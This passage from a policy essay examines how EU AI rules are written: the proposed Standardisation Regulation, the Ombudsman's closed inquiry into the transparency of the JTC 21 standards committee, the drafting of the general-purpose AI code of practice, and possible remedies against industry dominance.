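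On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. It aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", its fallback when standards are not ready. Companies could use interim texts to support claims of compliance. Other standards organisations could contribute, and smaller firms would find it easier to take part. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology.

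A fallback that the Commission is prepared to use would weaken anyone who gains from stalling. But shorter deadlines favour participants with full-time staff, and some outside standards organisations are industry consortia with high membership fees. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text and can add disclosure rules.

### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes, and to apply rules on balance like those for its own expert groups.

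European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho found that hard to reconcile with a 2016 court ruling that the Commission must monitor the work in detail. The Commission then accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the finished standards, but maintained that the technical content was up to the standards bodies.

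The standards bodies' secrecy remained an issue. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted in a second letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and participants' names. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

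The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still stressed the importance of transparency and made several suggestions, encouraging the Commission to use the means it has to get more openness from the standards bodies.

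The decision clears the Commission of maladministration, but it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because none of her three findings concerns the share of experts from industry. Her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, and it can't compel the Commission to follow its suggestions. The campaigners won support for part of their demand, but the experts' affiliations are still not public.

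### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act left the detailed rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The Commission chose independent chairs to write it, including Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and published their names. The Commission received 430 written submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part.

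Access was less equal than it appears from those numbers. Under the Commission's plan, only the companies that make the models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory considered this at least as friendly to industry as the standards committee. There is a case for such meetings, since only the companies could explain what a given safety test would involve, but they also let the companies argue for weaker rules with nobody there to contradict them.

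Unlike JTC 21's drafts, each version of the code was public, so outsiders could compare them. The second draft, in December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the drafters were making a legal requirement optional. The drafters had a legal argument, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems also discriminate. The final code, published in July 2025, named four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights.

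Some companies also objected to the code. Meta refused to sign it, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

Meta's refusal is some evidence against complete capture, but it also shows where the companies' bargaining power came from. A voluntary code is of little use if the main developers reject it, so the drafters had to keep asking what the companies would accept. No civil society group could make a comparable threat. The timing of the change on discrimination fits company pressure and the drafters' reading of the law equally well, and the public drafts can't show which it was. Publishing the drafts did let critics object four months before the code was final. By contrast, if a working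 group in JTC 21 drops a sentence before the public enquiry, people outside the committee may never know it existed.

### What the remedies can do

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would make several others possible. JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer, and each consultant's client for the work, without attributing remarks to anyone. Members would then know when seven speakers represent the same company, and they could count industry's share directly instead of estimating it from two rival surveys. Some consultants might leave rather than name their clients, and the committee could lose useful expertise, but companies should not help write rules that will bind others without being named. Disclosure would not even out staff time. A claimants' association would know who Microsoft's delegates are but would still have to match their hours.

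Seat limits directly restrict how many participants a company can have. The Commission rejected using the rules for its expert groups partly because experts would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that make AI systems. But those rules demand independence mainly from people appointed in a personal capacity, and let organisations sit openly as representatives of an interest. JTC 21 could likewise allow companies to take part as companies and limit each corporate group to one voice per working group, however many countries it has offices in. Without disclosure, the limit would be easy to evade. It would also have to apply to the national committees, where the votes originate, and to any small drafting group.

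Paying people to take part addresses the problem of time, and SBS and ETUC have shown that funded organisations can win positions of some influence. But the grants are small, and the Commission acknowledges that the organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. Funding also makes groups dependent on the Commission, which they may need to criticise. A levy on companies that sell high-risk systems, paid into an independently managed fund, would reduce that dependence. Some of the money should go to people affected by the systems, since none of the four funded bodies exists to represent welfare claimants.

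Published reasons are the best protection against quiet changes. American federal agencies must respond to significant public comments when they issue a rule, and courts can strike down rules that ignore them. CEN and CENELEC could publish the enquiry comments on each AI standard with a short answer to each, leaving out personal details. This would take time the committee says it doesn't have, and a determined drafter can write a plausible answer to any comment. But without these answers, when a standard skips the Formal Vote, a claimants' group would have to wait for the next edition to learn whether anyone had considered its comment. Meanwhile, companies would be using the current edition to show that they comply with the law.
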